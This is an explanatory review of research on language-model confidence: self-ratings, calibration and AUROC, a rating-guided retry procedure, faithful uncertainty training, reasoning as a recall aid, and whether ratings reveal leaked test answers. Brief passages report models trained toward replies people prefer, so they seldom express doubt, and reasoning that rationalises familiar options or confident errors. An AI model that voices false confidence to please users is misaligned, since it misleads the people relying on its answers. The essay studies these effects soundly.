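A user who can't check an answer can ask the model how sure it is. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that such self-ratings from nine models broadly predicted which answers were right, but that the models did not consistently write longer reasoning when their ratings were low. The researchers then developed a procedure that uses the ratings to decide whether a model should accept its answer or try again.

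In the first step, the model reads a problem and rates, from 0 to 1, how likely it is to know the answer. The prompt forbids any calculation or partial answer, so the rating is a kind of quick answer too. Cao and colleagues call it a "feeling of knowing", after the human judgement of that name. The model then solves the problem with written reasoning, rates its answer and gives a short reason for the rating.

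A small classifier, trained on the same model's ratings for 100 other problems, uses the two numbers to decide whether to accept the answer. If the classifier rejects the answer, the model tries again, up to four attempts in all. On each new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, the ratings and the reasons for them, but not its earlier reasoning, which could lead it to repeat a mistake. If the model makes more than one attempt, a separate judge reads them all in random order and picks one. The judge doesn't see the ratings, and it can't merge attempts or write a new answer.

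One question asked for the present-day Vietnamese province where the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its chances at 0.30 before solving and its first answer at 0.18. It named a different province in each of its four attempts, and the judge correctly picked the second, Nam Dinh.

The main tests all used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Benchmark | Questions | One attempt (%) | Full procedure (%) |
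|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified (expert-level questions) | 668 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 388 | 74.3 | 84.3 |
| R-Bench-V (problems with images) | 803 | 36.1 | 41.1 |
| All | 1,859 | 48.3 | 56.9 |

The procedure averaged 2.4 attempts per question and raised the cost from 29 to 78 cents. Making four attempts at every question and having a model produce a final answer from them scored 53.7% and cost $1.42. These costs are only rough. On HLE-Verified, the paper lists a method that averaged 1.7 attempts as cheaper than a single attempt.

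The gain could come more from the extra attempts and the judge than from the ratings. Cao and colleagues checked this on 100 questions. Claude got 44% right in one attempt, 47% with the full procedure, and 45.7% when it retried at random with the same average number of attempts. The difference between the last two, about one question in a hundred, is no evidence that the ratings improve accuracy. The ratings did help to show when to stop. When the full procedure accepted a first answer, that answer was right 77% of the time, compared with 43% when it stopped at random.

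The ratings were also of little help with confident errors. Among problems with low ratings after the first attempt, accuracy rose from 16% to 42%. Among those with high ratings, it fell from 67% to 64%, so about a third of the confident answers were wrong and stayed wrong. Ratings varied little between attempts at the same problem (the typical standard deviation was 0.05, compared with 0.27 across problems), so they could be used to identify which problems were hard for the model, but not to choose among its answers.

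### Calibration and discrimination

Much of the work on self-ratings goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). In one of its methods, a model answers a question and is then asked whether the answer is true. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "true" rather than "false". *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, a review by Steyvers and Peters (2025), reports that confidence read from probabilities usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than confidence the model states in words.

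Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. To measure it, researchers put answers with similar ratings into groups and compute

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher ratings than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

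Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives every answer a 60% chance of being right. Model B gives its right answers a 90% chance and its wrong ones 80%.

| | Rating of the six right answers (%) | Rating of the four wrong answers (%) | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 90 | 80 | 38 | 1.0 |

A user can't find Model A's four errors from its confidence ratings, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Model B is badly overconfident, but a user who knew how its ratings relate to accuracy could reject every answer rated below 85% and keep only right answers.

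Real models differ in both respects. The next table shows how five of the nine models Cao and colleagues examined rated their own answers on the 100 training problems.

| Model | AUROC | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.87 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.76 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.74 | 53 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.66 | 52 |

Claude and Gemini separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, although Gemini's ratings were much further from its real accuracy. The classifier trained on both of Gemini's ratings cut this error to 15 points. Someone with an answer key can correct poor calibration this way because the ratings only need rescaling, but rescaling can't help if right and wrong answers have the same ratings.

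### How the ratings compare with people's

Steyvers and Peters find that people and models given the same task both tend to be overconfident, and that their confidence can be about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidence may also arise in similar ways in both. Koriat proposed in 2012 that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with each other. Semantic entropy applies a similar idea to a model's repeated answers.

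Human confidence probably rests on a second judgement, separate from the one that produced the answer, whereas a model may make no such judgement unless a prompt asks for it. Models are also worse than people at separating their own beliefs from those of a speaker they are interpreting.

People use response time to judge whether someone else knows an answer, but it means little with a standard language model. They also rely heavily on phrases such as "I'm not sure", which models seldom use. Steyvers and Peters suggest that this is partly because developers train models towards replies that people prefer, and people tend to prefer replies that don't express doubt.

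### Hedging instead of declining

A model that can't separate its right answers from its errors has to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. They found AUROCs of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 in earlier studies of factual questions, and conjecture that models may never separate truth from error well enough to avoid this trade-off.

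They argue that models should answer and express their doubt. They call this "faithful uncertainty", which means a model's wording should match how likely it is to give the same answer again. They reserve the term "hallucination" for confident errors, so a hedged error would no longer count as one. They also want tool-using models to search when their confidence is low, instead of looking up everything or nothing.

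The strongest objection is that hedging leaves the user to sort the right answers from the wrong ones. Model A in the example could honestly attach "I'm about 60% sure" to all ten answers, and the user would still not know which four to discard. Yona and colleagues can fairly reply that the user at least gets six right answers and a reason to check all ten. This helps when checking is easy, as with a date in an encyclopedia, but much less when the user asked the model because no other source was at hand.

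Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence of an answer. The training program samples several answers to the same question to estimate how consistent the model is, and rewards scores that match this consistency. Smaller rewards for accuracy and format keep the scores from improving at the expense of the answer itself.

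The new step is a second self-rating, in which the model predicts what share of its confidence scores will match. The program compares this prediction with the actual share:

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

If 80% of the scores match and the model predicted 50%, *Z* is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. When an answer's scores are more faithful than average, the program multiplies that part of its training signal by 1 + *Z*, so answers with accurate predictions count for more.

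They trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets, scoring faithfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. With the same training but no second self-rating, Llama's score was 0.77 and Qwen's was 0.51. GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt written to make it express uncertainty.

However, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time should, by this standard, state it with full confidence. In Llama, the full method produced a more faithful model than the simpler training did, but that model's consistency was a worse guide to its accuracy. The Brier score, which measures the gap between consistency and accuracy (lower is better), fell from 0.33 to 0.26 with the full method and to 0.20 with the simpler training. In Qwen, the full method did better on both faithfulness and Brier score. Like semantic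 entropy, confidence scores based on consistency can flag guesses but not an error that the model repeats.

### When written reasoning finds a fact

Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning often helps a model recall a fact it has stored, such as where Oasis played their first show, even though there is nothing to work out as there is in a maths problem. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but that the model had failed to recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of those that did not appear to be stored.

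Reasoning helped most where quick answers were weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 percentage points for the least popular Wikipedia subjects and 11 for the most popular. It raised GPT-5's by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. The models also gave right answers more consistently, so the gains didn't come just from a wider spread of guesses. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still failed to recall 11 to 12% of the facts.

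*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason. The researchers tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, so the stored knowledge was the same. Reasoning didn't help detectably more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, which suggests that it was helping with recall itself.

Reasoning improves recall partly by giving the model extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, places and works. Real reasoning reached about 27.9% and 56.9%, so meaningless text supplied most of the gain on a single attempt. A single "Let me think." helped less, which suggests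 that length mattered, not just being in reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens brought no further improvement. When the model had many attempts at each question, real reasoning did clearly better than filler.

Reasoning also helps because stating related facts makes the answer easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then gave Gemini this list with reasoning switched off, after removing the statement that revealed the answer. Gemini again answered correctly, but it failed when given filler of the same length. Across both question sets, such lists of facts helped considerably more than filler.

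Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, which already writes out its reasoning, by only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and step-by-step prompts in 16 open models. Step-by-step prompts raised reasoning scores in 14 models but knowledge scores in only nine, and the overall change in knowledge scores was not significant.

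The kind of question may explain part of the disagreement. Many of the knowledge tests that Wang and colleagues used are multiple-choice, so the answer is among the options. Calderon and colleagues found that models had no more trouble with reversed questions than with direct ones when they could choose from a list. Reasoning helps less when a model only needs to recognise the answer. Many of the 16 models were also never trained to reason at length, and prompting them to do so may be a poor substitute for that training.

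### When reasoning elaborates an error

A model that brings up related facts can also bring up false ones. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check every fact in its own reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41% of the time when all the facts were true and 26% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, it was right 71% and 32% of the time, respectively.

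Much of the gap probably arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with a false fact still did worse, though the difference estimated this way was much smaller than the raw gap. This doesn't prove that the false fact caused the error, since one bad association could produce both. Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all true would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, but a user with a search engine could check the answer directly instead of checking the facts.

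Longer reasoning can also make a model hallucinate more or decline fewer questions. Yona and colleagues cite several studies that found such effects, and suggest that training rewards models for completing an answer. Readers may also find a wrong answer more convincing when plausible detail precedes it.

### When the answer is already there

Written reasoning may also make no difference to the answer, because the model would have given the same one at once. Wang and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could read the right option from three models' internal states before the models wrote anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, was 69 points higher than that of always choosing the most common letter. On two reasoning benchmarks, it was only 18 and 11 points higher.

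This fits the idea that the answer to a factual question is often available before the reasoning starts. But a classifier may be able to read the right option from the model's internal states even if the model hasn't settled on it, and the researchers didn't alter those states to see whether the final answer changed. A more direct test would compare the quick answer with the reasoned one on each question, then edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changes too.

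Wang and colleagues removed the correct option and made "none of the above" the right answer. A model that had worked out the original answer should then have selected "none of the above". On SciQ, accuracy fell sharply in all six models tested, and step-by-step prompting only partly helped. The models may be biased against choosing "none of the above", but the result suggests that their reasoning often justified whichever option looked most familiar.

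### Whether a self-rating can reveal a leak

Confidence ratings don't help detect a leaked test answer that the model remembers well. The model rates the answer highly and the answer is right, so the rating is good by every usual measure. Cao and colleagues' procedure would accept the answer on the first attempt.

Leaks can even make self-ratings look better than they are. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 new questions right and its ratings are useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. Now add 50 leaked questions, which it answers correctly and rates above all the others. Half of its right answers are now leaked ones, which are always rated above a wrong answer, and the other half are rated above a wrong answer 50% of the time. The AUROC rises to 0.75, about the same as Claude's, though the model is no better at judging its answers to new questions.

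A related approach compares a model's confidence ratings instead of relying on one. *MMBench-Live* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, does this with a method called PaCoST. The model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is correct, and the probability it assigns to that judgement serves as its confidence. The tester repeats this with a paraphrase of the question. If confidence is consistently higher for the original wording, the model may have seen it before. *MMBench-Live* treats this as a proxy and uses it to compare datasets, not to prove a leak. Like other rewording tests, it can miss a leak, and a poor paraphrase can distort its result.

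High confidence can also support an existing suspicion of contamination. Reddy and Karmakar describe methods that look for "peaked" outputs, in which nearly all the probability falls on one continuation. But a model should give an equally peaked output when asked for the capital of Illinois, Springfield, so peaked outputs don't distinguish a leaked answer from robust knowledge. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) instead cuts off the written reasoning, then tests whether the model does better on a benchmark than on a comparison version of it.

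*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether memorised data distorted its results. It used 751 questions built from published US life-expectancy tables, which many models have probably seen. The same patterns of overconfidence appeared in the 4,188 of 8,261 responses that showed no sign of relying on the tables, so memorised data didn't explain them. *HLE-Verified* (2026) found that models' confidence rose after its creators repaired faulty questions. Low confidence may therefore help to find badly written questions, which are a different problem from leaked ones.

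None of these checks compares a model's ratings with and without a known leak. Singh's invented tasks would allow this comparison, because nobody can work out their answers. A tester could ask two versions of a model, one that saw the leaked answers and one that didn't, to rate their own answers. If the first gave higher ratings, the exposure would have to be the cause. The test would also show whether the model can report that it remembers the question, which would be more useful to a tester than a report that it is sure.
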